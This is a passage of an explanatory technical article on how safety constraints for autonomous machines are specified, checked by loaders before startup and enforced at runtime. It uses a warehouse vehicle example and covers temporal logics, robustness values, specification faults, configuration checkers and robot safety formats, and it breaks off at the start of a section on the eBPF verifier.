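# Safety specifications checked at load time and safety enforced at run time in autonomous systems

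## The control loop and the points where a safety constraint can act

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works for long stretches without a human operator choosing its actions. Nearly all such systems must stay within limits, which engineers call safety constraints. A delivery robot must not run into people, for example, and an aircraft must not fly into the ground. Engineers have two main ways to hold a system to a constraint. They can write the constraint as a safety specification, a machine-readable statement of what the system must never do or which limits it must keep, and have a loader (the program that reads the specification) check it before the system starts. Or they can build a mechanism into the running system that checks each command and corrects it where necessary.

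*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a shift in safety-critical engineering, from relying only on guarantees that designers establish in advance to combining them with protection at run time. The shift is happening because autonomous systems are too complex, and their surroundings too uncertain, for those guarantees to be enough by themselves.

### A warehouse vehicle and its stopping distance

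One example is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse. Its top speed is 2 m/s (about 7 km/h), and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The brakes take hold 0.1 seconds after an obstacle comes into its sensor's view. These figures are invented, but such vehicles are common. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for driverless trucks, covers them under names such as "automated guided vehicle" and "autonomous mobile robot", with requirements for braking, speed control and the detection of people in the vehicle's path.

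The vehicle runs a control loop in which it senses, decides and acts many times a second. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever lies ahead, and sensors on the wheels measure speed. The control software compares these readings with the planned route and picks a command. The motor and brakes carry it out, the vehicle moves, and the next readings reflect the move. *An Improved Autonomous Emergency Braking Algorithm for AGVs* (Li and Qiu, 2025) describes such a loop on real guided vehicles. The software lays a series of rectangles along the vehicle's upcoming path and checks for scanner points inside them. Depending on which rectangle a point falls in, the vehicle slows down, brakes to a halt or makes an emergency stop.

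How far ahead must the vehicle look? During the reaction delay it rolls on at full speed v for time t, a distance of v·t. After that its speed falls steadily from v to zero, so it averages v/2, and at a deceleration of b the braking lasts v/b seconds. The braking distance is therefore v/2 times v/b, or v²/(2b). Together:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2b) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m

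Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing to 1 m/s cuts the vehicle's stopping distance to 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 m. Whether reaction or braking takes up more of that distance depends on the machine. *Advancing Digital Twin-Based Collision Avoidance* (Moldovan, Ulrich and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to forklifts with human drivers, assuming a reaction time of one second and a very strong deceleration of 10 m/s². A driver who can see only 2 m ahead must then stay below 6.6 km/h, and at that speed the forklift travels about 1.8 m before the brakes act. For the warehouse vehicle, braking takes up most of the distance. Faster electronics would shorten the stopping distance by at most 20 cm, whereas a wet floor that halved the deceleration would lengthen it from 1.2 to 2.2 m.

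Neither number is safe to take from a data sheet. *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which researchers pushed objects into the path of a guided vehicle. At 1.2 m/s the vehicle held its speed for some time before it suddenly slowed. The researchers suspected either a mechanical lag or software that delayed braking because there still seemed to be room, but could not tell which. They also noted an exception in the American standard of the time, under which the brakes could not be expected to prevent contact with an object or pedestrian that suddenly appeared inside the stopping distance. If someone steps out 0.8 m in front of the warehouse vehicle while it is travelling at full speed, the calculated impact speed is still about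 1.3 m/s, even with every part working as designed.

### States, actions, traces and the plant model

The **state** is the set of quantities that affect what happens next. For the vehicle, these are its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead (and, strictly, any command that has yet to take effect). An **action** is a command the controller can give, such as "brake fully" or "hold speed". The **plant model** is a mathematical description of how the machine and its surroundings respond to actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on run-time protection, represents it as a function F that takes a state x and an action u and returns the next state, x⁺ = F(x, u). In the vehicle's plant model, the speed stays the same for 0.1 s after a command to brake and then drops by 2 m/s per second, while the obstacle stays where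 it is.

A **trace** is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the system. The following extract is from a run in which the vehicle, at full speed, detects a storage rack 1.5 m ahead.

| Time | Speed | Distance to the rack | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m/s | 1.50 m | brake fully |
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m/s | 1.30 m | brake fully |
| 0.6 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | brake fully |
| 1.1 s | 0 m/s | 0.30 m | stay at rest |

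All of this holds for the model, but real machines deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from the model becomes invalid once the deviation is significant. The surroundings also matter. ISO notes that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safe operation, and sets out in an annex how to prepare it. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain that a mathematical proof can cover all of a model's infinitely many possible behaviours but cannot show that the model is realistic. Designers can make a model harder to falsify by making it less exact. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way below a known maximum speed, and allow for bounded errors in the sensors and brakes. Li and Qiu take the simpler precaution of calculating with a lower deceleration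 than the vehicle can achieve.

A system can satisfy a safety constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Suppose the vehicle in the plant model is 1.0 m from the rack, travelling at 2 m/s with its brakes still off. It satisfies the constraint "no contact", but it needs 1.2 m to stop, so contact is certain if it can only brake. A mechanism that acts only when the constraint fails would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the safe set, the states from which the system can continue to satisfy it indefinitely. For the vehicle with its brakes off, a state belongs to the safe set only if the distance ahead is at least 0.1·v + v²/4.

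### Safety properties and liveness properties

Requirements on traces come in two basic kinds. A **safety property** rules out something bad: "the vehicle never touches a person", or "the speed never exceeds 2 m/s". A **liveness property** demands that something good eventually happens, such as "the vehicle reaches the loading dock". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its standard form. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Their definitions are:

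- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P.

A recording of a collision proves that the vehicle broke the rule against collisions, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. But no finite recording can prove that the vehicle will never reach the dock, since it might arrive after the recording stops. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the vehicle must reach the dock within 90 seconds, a recording of those 90 seconds is enough to show that it failed.

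Many everyday requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For example, "deliver the pallet without touching anyone" splits into "never touch anyone" and "eventually deliver the pallet". The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof needs an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the vehicle, a natural candidate is "there is enough distance ahead to stop". A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the remaining distance in whole metres.

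A vehicle can avoid running into people by never moving, so Mitsch and colleagues proved liveness as well as safety for their ground robots. They showed that the robots keep clear of obstacles, and that the rules for doing so still leave them enough freedom to reach waypoints and get through intersections.

It is also not obvious what a safety constraint should forbid. If a forklift drives into the vehicle while it is standing still, the constraint "never touches anything" is violated, though the vehicle could not have prevented it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use several definitions of safety. Static safety excludes collisions with stationary obstacles. Passive safety excludes every collision that happens while the robot is moving. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. Choosing a definition means deciding who is to blame for a collision,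 and someone has to do that before software can check or enforce the constraint.

### Where a constraint can act

A safety constraint can enter the vehicle's operation at four points. The first is the written specification, which lies outside the control loop. In it, an engineer states that the vehicle's speed must stay at or below 2 m/s and that the vehicle must not touch a person while it is moving. The engineer may use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or before something else. The three later points all depend on this specification.

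At load time, the loader reads the specification together with the vehicle's settings and decides whether the vehicle may start. For example, a settings file might give a top speed of 2 m/s and a protective zone, the stretch ahead in which any obstacle triggers the brakes, of 1.0 m. Using the formula above, the loader can calculate that the vehicle needs 1.2 m and reject the file before the vehicle moves or endangers anyone. The loader no longer runs once the vehicle is under way, so it cannot respond if the brakes wear out during operation.

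During operation, a constraint can act on each command after the controller chooses it and before the system carries it out. In the scheme of Hobbs and colleagues, the controller produces a desired action, and a separate mechanism turns it into the actual action sent to the motor and brakes. The mechanism changes the desired action only if it is unsafe, and then as little as possible. Shields, which engineers compute from a plant model and a specification, act at this point.

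The last possibility is a takeover, in which a monitor hands the machine to a backup controller when the main controller is about to take the system out of the safe set. The backup is simpler, and engineers have verified it more thoroughly. For the warehouse vehicle, it might only brake in a straight line. Hobbs and colleagues describe a takeover in which the main controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

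Terms for run-time mechanisms vary between fields, which can make papers hard to compare. Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance" both for changing single commands and for handing over control. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) distinguishes the two, and notes that roboticists use "shield" for a filter on commands, while researchers in formal methods may use it for a controller computed from temporal-logic specifications. In work on language models, "supervisor" often means an additional model that criticises the output but provides no certificate of safety.

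### Specification and enforcement

A specification describes what must hold, and an enforcement mechanism makes it hold, so a designer does not have to choose between them.

A shield needs a specification to enforce, and if the specification is poor, the shield enforces the wrong thing. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) points out that designers usually compute shields from a simple division of physical states into safe and unsafe. A vehicle approaching an obstacle should avoid a collision, but it should also obey speed rules and limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), since a violent stop can injure people too. A shield that perfectly enforces a specification covering only collisions can still permit such a stop.

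A vehicle can violate a validated specification at run time. Suppose the loader accepts a file that limits the speed to 2 m/s, but a faulty controller orders 3 m/s. The vehicle will travel at 3 m/s unless some component applies the limit to the motor command, or someone has proved beforehand that the controller never gives such an order. The loader prevents a vehicle from starting with settings that fail its checks. How much protection this gives after startup depends on what the checks covered.

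Research on load-time checking and run-time enforcement has developed partly separately. Like earlier work, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of run-time safety for software agents, treats enforcement as a discipline distinct from verification. Verification establishes whether a system's traces satisfy a property, while enforcement changes the traces so that they do. Engineering proposals tend to combine the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which engineers verify properties before operation and translate them into monitors and enforceable constraints. A separate run-time layer then applies these, with a verified safe controller as a fallback.

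Designers have to decide how much to settle before the vehicle starts and how much to leave to mechanisms that act while it drives. The decision depends on expressiveness, verifiability and coverage. Expressiveness concerns which constraints engineers can state and carry out at each point on the loop, since "never faster than 2 m/s" and "eventually reaches the dock" are very different demands. Verifiability concerns what someone must prove, and what everyone must take on trust, before they can rely on a guarantee. This includes the loader's code, the laser scanner and the figure of 2 m/s² for the brakes. Coverage is how many of the things that go wrong in a warehouse the constraint addresses, such as wet floors, falling loads and people who step out from behind a rack.

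## Writing a safety constraint that a machine can check

"Keep a safe distance from people" is clear enough for a human driver, but a program can check it only after someone has decided which distance to measure, how large it must be and when the rule applies. Engineers can record these decisions in several notations, from a single number to formulas that describe behavior over time.

### One constraint in four notations

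The simplest safety constraint that a machine can check is a numeric limit, such as a line in the vehicle's settings file that sets the minimum distance to 1.2 m. Anyone can read it, and a loader can compare it with other settings. But 1.2 m is the stopping distance at full speed, so the limit is stricter than necessary when the vehicle moves more slowly. The number also does not specify whether the vehicle should measure from its scanner or from its front edge.

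A state invariant, which must hold in every state, can relate several quantities to each other. Let d be the distance in metres to the nearest person ahead and v the speed in m/s. In every state in which the vehicle is not under a command to brake, the invariant requires the distance that defines the safe set:

d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/4

The required distance falls to zero when the vehicle stops, so a person may walk right up to it. However, an invariant applies to one state at a time, so engineers must add a record of past events to the state before an invariant can express a rule about order, such as "after braking for a person, wait until a worker presses the reset button".

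Linear temporal logic (LTL) can. An LTL formula combines propositions, each of which is true or false at every step of a trace, by means of these symbols:

- ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then".
- ○φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- □φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

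Let *close* mean that a person is nearer than the stopping distance, *brake* that the vehicle is under a command to brake, and *reset* that a worker is pressing the button. The rule becomes:

□(close → (brake U reset))

Whenever a person is too close, the vehicle must brake and keep braking until the reset. The symbol U also requires the reset to come eventually. If nobody ever presses the button, the vehicle stands still forever, which is harmless but violates the formula. Engineers who want only the safety part write a "weak until", (brake U reset) ∨ □brake.

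A program can check an LTL formula step by step. For example, φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. As Yu, Lee and Bae (2026) explain in *Unfolding Continuous Time*, this method does not carry over directly to continuous time, where no moment has a next one. LTL also has no units, so someone must first turn measurements in metres and seconds into true-or-false propositions.

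Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic for continuous quantities, now known as signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements are inequalities between measured quantities, and its temporal operators carry time bounds:

□[0,600](d < 1.2 → ◇[0,1.1](v = 0))

Here □[0,600] means "at every moment from 0 to 600 seconds from now", and ◇[0,1.1] means "at some moment within the following 1.1 seconds". So whenever a person is nearer than 1.2 m during those ten minutes, the vehicle must come to rest within 1.1 s, the time it needs to stop from full speed. The until operator can also have time bounds. φ U[a,b] ψ requires ψ to hold at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ to hold from now up to and including that moment.

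### Robustness values

A yes-or-no verdict hides how close a trace came to a violation. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore proposed giving temporal formulas numerical values. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, define such a robustness value, written ρ, by replacing each logical symbol with an arithmetical operation:

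- ρ(d ≥ c) = d − c, the margin by which the inequality holds.
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of the two values, and ρ(φ ∨ ψ) the larger.
- ρ(□φ) is the lowest value of φ over the time interval, and ρ(◇φ) the highest.
- For φ U ψ, take each moment in the interval and find the smaller of two numbers: the value of ψ at that moment and the lowest value of φ up to then. The robustness is the highest result over all these moments.

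Suppose the requirement is "always at least 1.2 m", or □(d ≥ 1.2), and the scanner measures 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3 m. Then:

ρ = min(3.0 − 1.2, 2.0 − 1.2, 1.5 − 1.2, 1.3 − 1.2) = min(1.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 m

Donzé and colleagues proved that a trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. They also proved that if a trace has a robustness of 0.1 m, every trace that differs from it by less than 0.1 m at each moment also satisfies the formula. Scanner errors of less than 0.1 m therefore cannot have hidden a violation at any of the four readings.

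Someone could lean towards the vehicle and back between two readings without affecting the result. This is true both for *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020), which takes the minimum over the sampled moments, as above, and for Donzé and colleagues, who join the samples with straight lines. Mixed units are another problem. If the formula also limits the speed to 2 m/s and the vehicle reaches 1.95 m/s, the minimum is the speed margin of 0.05 rather than the distance margin of 0.1, although metres and metres per second are not comparable. Engineers first have to decide what speed margin to treat as equivalent to a given distance margin.

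### Contracts and declared operating domains

The 1.2 m limit assumes a dry floor, because the vehicle needs more room to stop on a wet one. Engineers can record such conditions in an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption A about the circumstances with a guarantee G about the system. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, expresses both as temporal formulas. A trace satisfies the contract if A → G holds on it. For the warehouse vehicle, A could be "the floor always allows a deceleration of 2 m/s², and nobody steps out inside the stopping distance", and G could be "the vehicle never touches a person while it is moving".

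Because this contract is an "if … then" statement that assumes a dry floor, a run on a wet floor satisfies it even if the vehicle hits someone. The contract defines what the vehicle's makers are responsible for, but it protects people only if someone also makes sure the floor stays dry.

A declared operating domain collects these conditions for the whole machine. It might specify dry, level concrete, loads of up to one tonne, and people who walk rather than run. Limits and proofs apply only inside this domain. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between a proof about a model and a fact about a real machine. The paper collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time protection published between 2014 and 2024. It concludes that researchers rarely state assumptions in a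 precise and testable form, and that assumptions about sensing and perception are often too vague. For example, a program can test "the scanner gets an echo from at least 95% of its beams" while the vehicle drives, but "good visibility" is too vague to test.

### Four faults in a specification

A specification is inconsistent if no trace can satisfy it. Suppose one engineer requires the vehicle to always stay at least 1.2 m from people, and another requires it to come within 0.5 m of a worker every ten minutes so that it can be unloaded. Each rule is sensible, but no trace can satisfy both.

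A specification is unrealizable if some traces satisfy it but no controller can guarantee one against everything the plant model allows. "Always at least 1.2 m from people" is unrealizable even on its own. It holds if everyone keeps away, but the vehicle cannot stop a person from walking up to it. The LTL formula with the reset button is also unrealizable, because the vehicle cannot make a worker press the button. Engineers can repair such a rule by adding an assumption about people or by limiting it to what the vehicle controls, as in the STL formula, which requires a stop within 1.1 s.

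That formula can in turn be vacuously satisfied. If a test run takes place in an empty warehouse, nobody ever comes nearer than 1.2 m, and the vehicle passes without showing that it can brake. It also passes if its scanner is dead and the recorded distance never drops. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, report a more extreme case from a survey of people who knew temporal logic. The task was to formalize a requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One respondent wrote:

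◇[0,30](v > 100 → □[0,20](v > 100))

Every possible trace satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false then, so the implication is true. If the speed is above 100 the whole time, it is above 100 for the first 20 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. The respondent needed ∧ instead of →. Software can find some of these faults automatically, but it cannot determine what the engineer intended.

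For that reason, the hardest fault to find is a specification that is precise but wrong. The STL formula for the warehouse vehicle requires only that the vehicle be at rest at some moment within 1.1 s. A vehicle can satisfy this formula by stopping for an instant and then moving forward in short bursts until it touches the person.

*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar fault in ArduPilot, an open-source platform for drones. The speed along each of two axes stayed within the limit while the actual speed exceeded it. If the warehouse vehicle drove diagonally at 1.8 m/s along each axis of the floor plan, it would pass a 2 m/s check on each axis, but its true speed would be about 2.5 m/s and its stopping distance almost 1.9 m. In several systems the researchers also broke speed limits by sending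 NaN ("not a number", a value that stands for an undefined result) or negative speeds. For example, −3 m/s passes a check that rejects only values above 2 m/s.

In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016) wrote rules to check whether a farm robot's cameras were working. One rule required the image to contain a wide enough range of brightness values. Another required the software to find more than 900 points on a known landmark. The brightness rule caught a covered lens and an overexposed image, but images from partly covered lenses passed both rules.

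### What a predicate leaves out

A formula can also fail because one of its predicates is defined too narrowly. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule needs two predicates, "FileRead" and "Send". Schneider points out that it captures the intention only if "Send" is true of every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep inside the system. If the definition omits one, a program can leak the file without violating the formula.

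The warehouse vehicle has the same problem with the word "moving". Suppose an engineer writes □(moving → ¬contact) and defines *moving* as "the drive motor is turning". If the vehicle rolls down a ramp with its motor off and hits someone, the trace still satisfies the formula. To find the omission, someone has to know all the ways the vehicle can move, because the formula doesn't show them.

Reviewers do not reliably catch faulty specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether every plan that satisfied each one would win, some would lose, or no such plan existed. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more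 often than right, because they tended to accept the specifications. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, though only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar. The game was far simpler than a warehouse, since the opponents never moved.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, warns that tools don't catch these misunderstandings, because they apply the formula as written. One remedy is to show engineers examples of what a formula means. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes an STL debugger that does this. The researchers used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, even though they have backgrounds in logic.

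### From missing specifications to SafeManip

Until recently, many robotics teams had no testable safety specification. Zizyte and colleagues belonged to a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tested more than 25 autonomous systems in the decade before 2021 by replaying recorded runs, altering values in the messages between components and observing the result. Most of the systems came without such a specification.

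The study covers five proprietary systems in detail, and only one of them, an unmanned ground vehicle, had a concrete specification. The testers found 27 bugs in the vehicle, 22 of them only because they checked safety conditions as well as looking for software crashes. For the other systems, they derived simple conditions from manuals and normal behaviour, such as the longest acceptable gap between two messages, and found violations of these too. In a robot built to assist people, they found that one part could collide with another. The developers did not fix the bug, and a collision during later use damaged the tool at the end of the robot's arm beyond repair.

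*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much specifications for robots have since advanced. It presents a benchmark for simulated robot arms that do household tasks. It draws on a US manual of workplace hazards and the US Food Code, and sorts the dangers into eight categories, including unstable grasps, contamination from raw food and reaching into half-open drawers. It then gives ten template formulas in a version of LTL for finite traces. For example, □(released → ◇settled) requires every object the robot releases to come to rest eventually. Each predicate has its own numerical definition. An object counts as settled if something suitable supports it, it moves at less than 5 cm/s relative to that support, and the gripper is more than 1 cm away.

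Most of the templates would not have worked as intended if applied literally, partly because of the word "eventually". An object that has not settled might still do so until the last frame, so a program can establish a violation only at the end of the recording, when no frames remain to show whether the robot recovers. The researchers therefore gave every "eventually" a timeout of 100 frames, or 5 seconds. They replaced ◇settled with ¬timeout U settled, which requires the object to settle before the time runs out.

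The template for grasping, □(grasped → (stable U released)), could report false violations and miss real ones. It counted a violation whenever a recording ended with the robot still holding an object correctly, and it could count an object that slipped out of the gripper and landed as released. The researchers replaced the template with two formulas. One uses a weak until to check that the grip stays firm, and the other checks that the robot let go intentionally. In all, the ten templates became 20 formulas.

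The definitions matter as much as the formulas. SafeManip counts a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, or one second, to exclude brief grazes. That tolerance may suit a kitchen robot, but with it a warehouse vehicle could knock a person over and still satisfy "no forbidden contact" if the contact lasted less than a second.

Huang and colleagues used the formulas to test seven AI models that control robot arms. On RoboCasa365, a set of 50 simulated kitchen tasks, between 29% and 42% of each model's attempts violated at least one formula. On LIBERO, a set of 40 mostly simpler tabletop tasks, between 3% and 27% did. On the kitchen tasks, the rate rose from 12% for the shortest to 60% for the longest. Some attempts achieved their goal but violated a formula along the way, so a benchmark that records only success would have missed those violations.

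False alarms probably explain little of this. When the researchers ran the same checks on recordings of people operating the arms, they found violations in 0.73% of cases on RoboCasa365, compared with 6.6% for the models. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations the program found in the human recordings across both sets. But the reviewer examined only 19 cases that the program had passed, so the audit gives much weaker evidence about violations the program missed.

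Vacuous satisfaction could also distort the comparison, because a robot that gets stuck early never grasps or releases anything and so has little opportunity to violate a formula. The researchers therefore also divided the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a formula applied. By this measure, the risk in the kitchen still rose, from about 0.03 violations per occasion in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. All these figures depend on a simulator that supplies the exact position of every object and a complete list of contacts. A physical robot would have to estimate both from its sensors, and if those estimates were wrong, the check could return the wrong result even with a correct formula.

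## What a loader can check before the system runs

A loader works while the machine stands still, so it has time for thorough checks. For the warehouse vehicle, the file is a manifest, which declares the vehicle's limits, the parts it relies on and the rules it must follow:

```
format_version: 3
max_speed: 2.0 m/s
reaction_delay: 0.1 s
braking: 2.0 m/s2
protective_distance: 1.0 m
obstacle_sensor: front_scanner
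brake: service_brake
rule: always (close -> (brake_on weak_until reset))
signature: 7f3a...
```

In the rule, *close* means something ahead is nearer than the protective distance. A good loader will reject this manifest, even though each line looks reasonable by itself.

### The sequence of checks

| Check | Example of a fault | Work for the loader |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a missing colon, or the misspelling "protective_distnace" | one pass through the file |
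| Types and units | "fast" instead of a number, or 2.0 without a unit | a lookup for each field |
| Ranges | a speed of −3 m/s, or braking of 20 m/s² | a comparison or two for each field |
| References | a scanner that this vehicle does not have | a lookup in the list of connected parts |
| Agreement between fields | a protective distance shorter than the stopping distance | a short calculation |
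| Consistency and realizability | two rules that no trace can satisfy together | possibly a long search |
| Signature and version | an altered file, or one written for older brakes | one cryptographic calculation and a comparison |

Many loaders ignore field names they do not recognize and fill in a default for any missing field. Such a loader would ignore the misspelled field in the first row and give the vehicle the default protective distance instead of the specified one. A strict loader rejects unknown names.

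Range checks must reject NaN, the "not a number" value that bypassed speed limits in the Carnegie Mellon tests. The test "accept only if the speed is between 0 and 2" rejects NaN, but "reject if the speed is above 2" accepts it, because any comparison of size with NaN is false. The braking figure also needs an upper limit, because too high a value would make the agreement check unreliable. At 20 m/s², the calculated stopping distance would shrink to 0.3 m.

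The manifest above passes the first four checks and fails the fifth. From the declared speed, delay and braking, the loader calculates a stopping distance of 1.2 m, but the manifest declares a protective distance of only 1.0 m. With these settings, a vehicle travelling at full speed when its scanner detected a rack 1.0 m ahead would hit the rack at about 0.9 m/s. An engineer can correct the file by raising the protective distance to 1.2 m or by lowering the top speed to 1.8 m/s, which reduces the stopping distance to 0.99 m. The loader should leave that choice to the engineer, because the file doesn't show which number is wrong.

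The calculation stays easy even if the manifest gives ranges, such as braking between 2.0 and 2.6 m/s² depending on the load. Stopping distance grows with speed and delay and shrinks with stronger braking, so the loader only has to test the highest speed, the longest delay and the weakest braking. For more complicated relations, the worst combination may not be obvious. The loader then needs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. It runs the solver to look for values that would break the requirement, and accepts the manifest only if the solver proves that none exist.

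Temporal rules can require much more work. To show that the rules are consistent, a solver has to find one trace that satisfies them all. To show that they are realizable, it has to find a way for the vehicle to satisfy them whatever the people around it do. The rule in the manifest passes because it uses the weak "until", which the vehicle can satisfy by braking and never moving again. For rules in LTL, the time needed to check realizability can, in the worst case, grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, so it makes more sense for the manufacturer to run the check once than for every vehicle to repeat it each morning.

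The signature shows who approved the manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but the manifest may still be out of date. A file that the manufacturer signed two years ago for stronger brakes still has a valid signature, so the loader must also compare versions. If files arrive over a network, the loader should check the signature before parsing the file, because a hostile file could trigger bugs in the parser.

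If any check fails, the vehicle stays parked with its brakes on. If the loader only issued a warning or skipped the faulty line, the vehicle would run with limits that nobody approved. A specification that passes every check can still be wrong, because the loader does not verify the braking figure and a wet floor can make it false.

### Catching misconfigured robots

Agreement between fields is a practical problem in robotics because developers often build robots from ready-made components. Many use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which each component has its own settings and exchanges messages with others. *ROSpec* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for stating what each component requires. A component's developers write its specification, and developers who use the component describe their configuration. A program then compares the two before the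 robot runs.

The example on the *rospec* GitHub page concerns the elbow joint of a robot arm. The specification requires the joint's maximum acceleration to be zero or more. It also requires any configuration that sets a maximum acceleration to switch acceleration limits on. The sample configuration sets the maximum to 0 and leaves the limits off. Zero passes the range check, but setting a maximum with the limits off breaks the second requirement. The range check may also be too loose, because a joint with a maximum acceleration of zero could never start moving.

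The language also covers connections between components and assumptions about where the robot will work. Canelas and colleagues used it to model a medium-sized warehouse robot with nearly 20 components. They also examined 182 questions about misconfigurations from a robotics question-and-answer site and wrote partial specifications for components mentioned in them. This is good evidence that the language suits mistakes developers make in practice. How many of those mistakes it would prevent depends on whether component developers write specifications, and Canelas and colleagues note that components often lack even ordinary documentation.

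### What happens to a manifest after loading

After the loader accepts a limit, a running component still has to apply it. Two recent formats for robots controlled by AI models handle this differently.

Soul Spec is a format from ClawSouls for describing AI agents, including robots. Developers can declare safety "laws" in a file named soul.json, such as a law that forbids harming the user. Each law has a priority, a rule in natural language, a hard or soft label, and a scope that determines whom it concerns. A scanner called SoulScan checks that robots have such laws and that at least one has priority 0 or 1, the two highest levels.

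The language model that controls the robot never receives soul.json. It reads a separate text, SOUL.md, which contains instructions such as refusing to move if a person is within 1.0 m of the path. ClawSouls explain that an agent whose laws appear only in soul.json, and not in its prompt, will act as if the laws did not exist. SoulScan therefore has a third rule, which reports an error if soul.json declares laws and SOUL.md has no matching instructions. ClawSouls call soul.json a specification, "not an enforcement mechanism".

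A loader could do little more with these laws. It can verify that a priority is a whole number, but "never harm a human" contains nothing to calculate with. One file for ClawSouls' sample robot declares a top speed of 1.0 m/s, and the other states the 1.0 m distance in prose. The published extracts give no reaction delay or braking figure, so a loader would be unable to run the agreement check that caught the warehouse manifest.

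ClawSouls also tested the laws on a simulated robot. In one version, a conventional program matched commands against patterns derived from soul.json, so the declared laws did affect behaviour. In the other, a language model had the laws in its prompt. Both versions refused to crash into a person and carried out harmless commands. But the published results list only five kinds of command, all blunt, such as "self-destruct", so they are little evidence of how either version handles less obvious dangers.

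RCAN is a protocol for sending commands to robots, and its configuration file stays in use after startup. According to RCAN's *Physical AI Safety*, the file sets a minimum confidence for each type of action, for example 0.85 for driving and 0.90 for handling objects. An AI model outputs a confidence score with each action it proposes. If the score is below the minimum, the software rejects the command before it reaches a motor. The file can also require a person's approval for certain actions, such as driving near people, and those commands wait until someone with sufficient authority sends a signed message.

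These limits apply to every command, but they depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. A model that is 95% confident and wrong passes the test, and the threshold does not restrict speed or distance. A valid value may also have an unwanted effect. The sample file sets the threshold for an emergency stop at 0.50, with a comment that emergency actions are always considered, but under the rule RCAN describes, the software would block an emergency stop that the model proposed with a confidence of 0.4. RCAN's developers are still measuring how often the thresholds reject commands and how long approval takes.

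### The eBPF verifier

A loader that accepts programs has to work out what each one could do, because a program, unlike a manifest, does not state its limits. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains such a loader. Users can add small programs to the kernel through a system called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), for instance to filter network traffic. Since an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, a component called the verifier examines each program before the kernel runs it.

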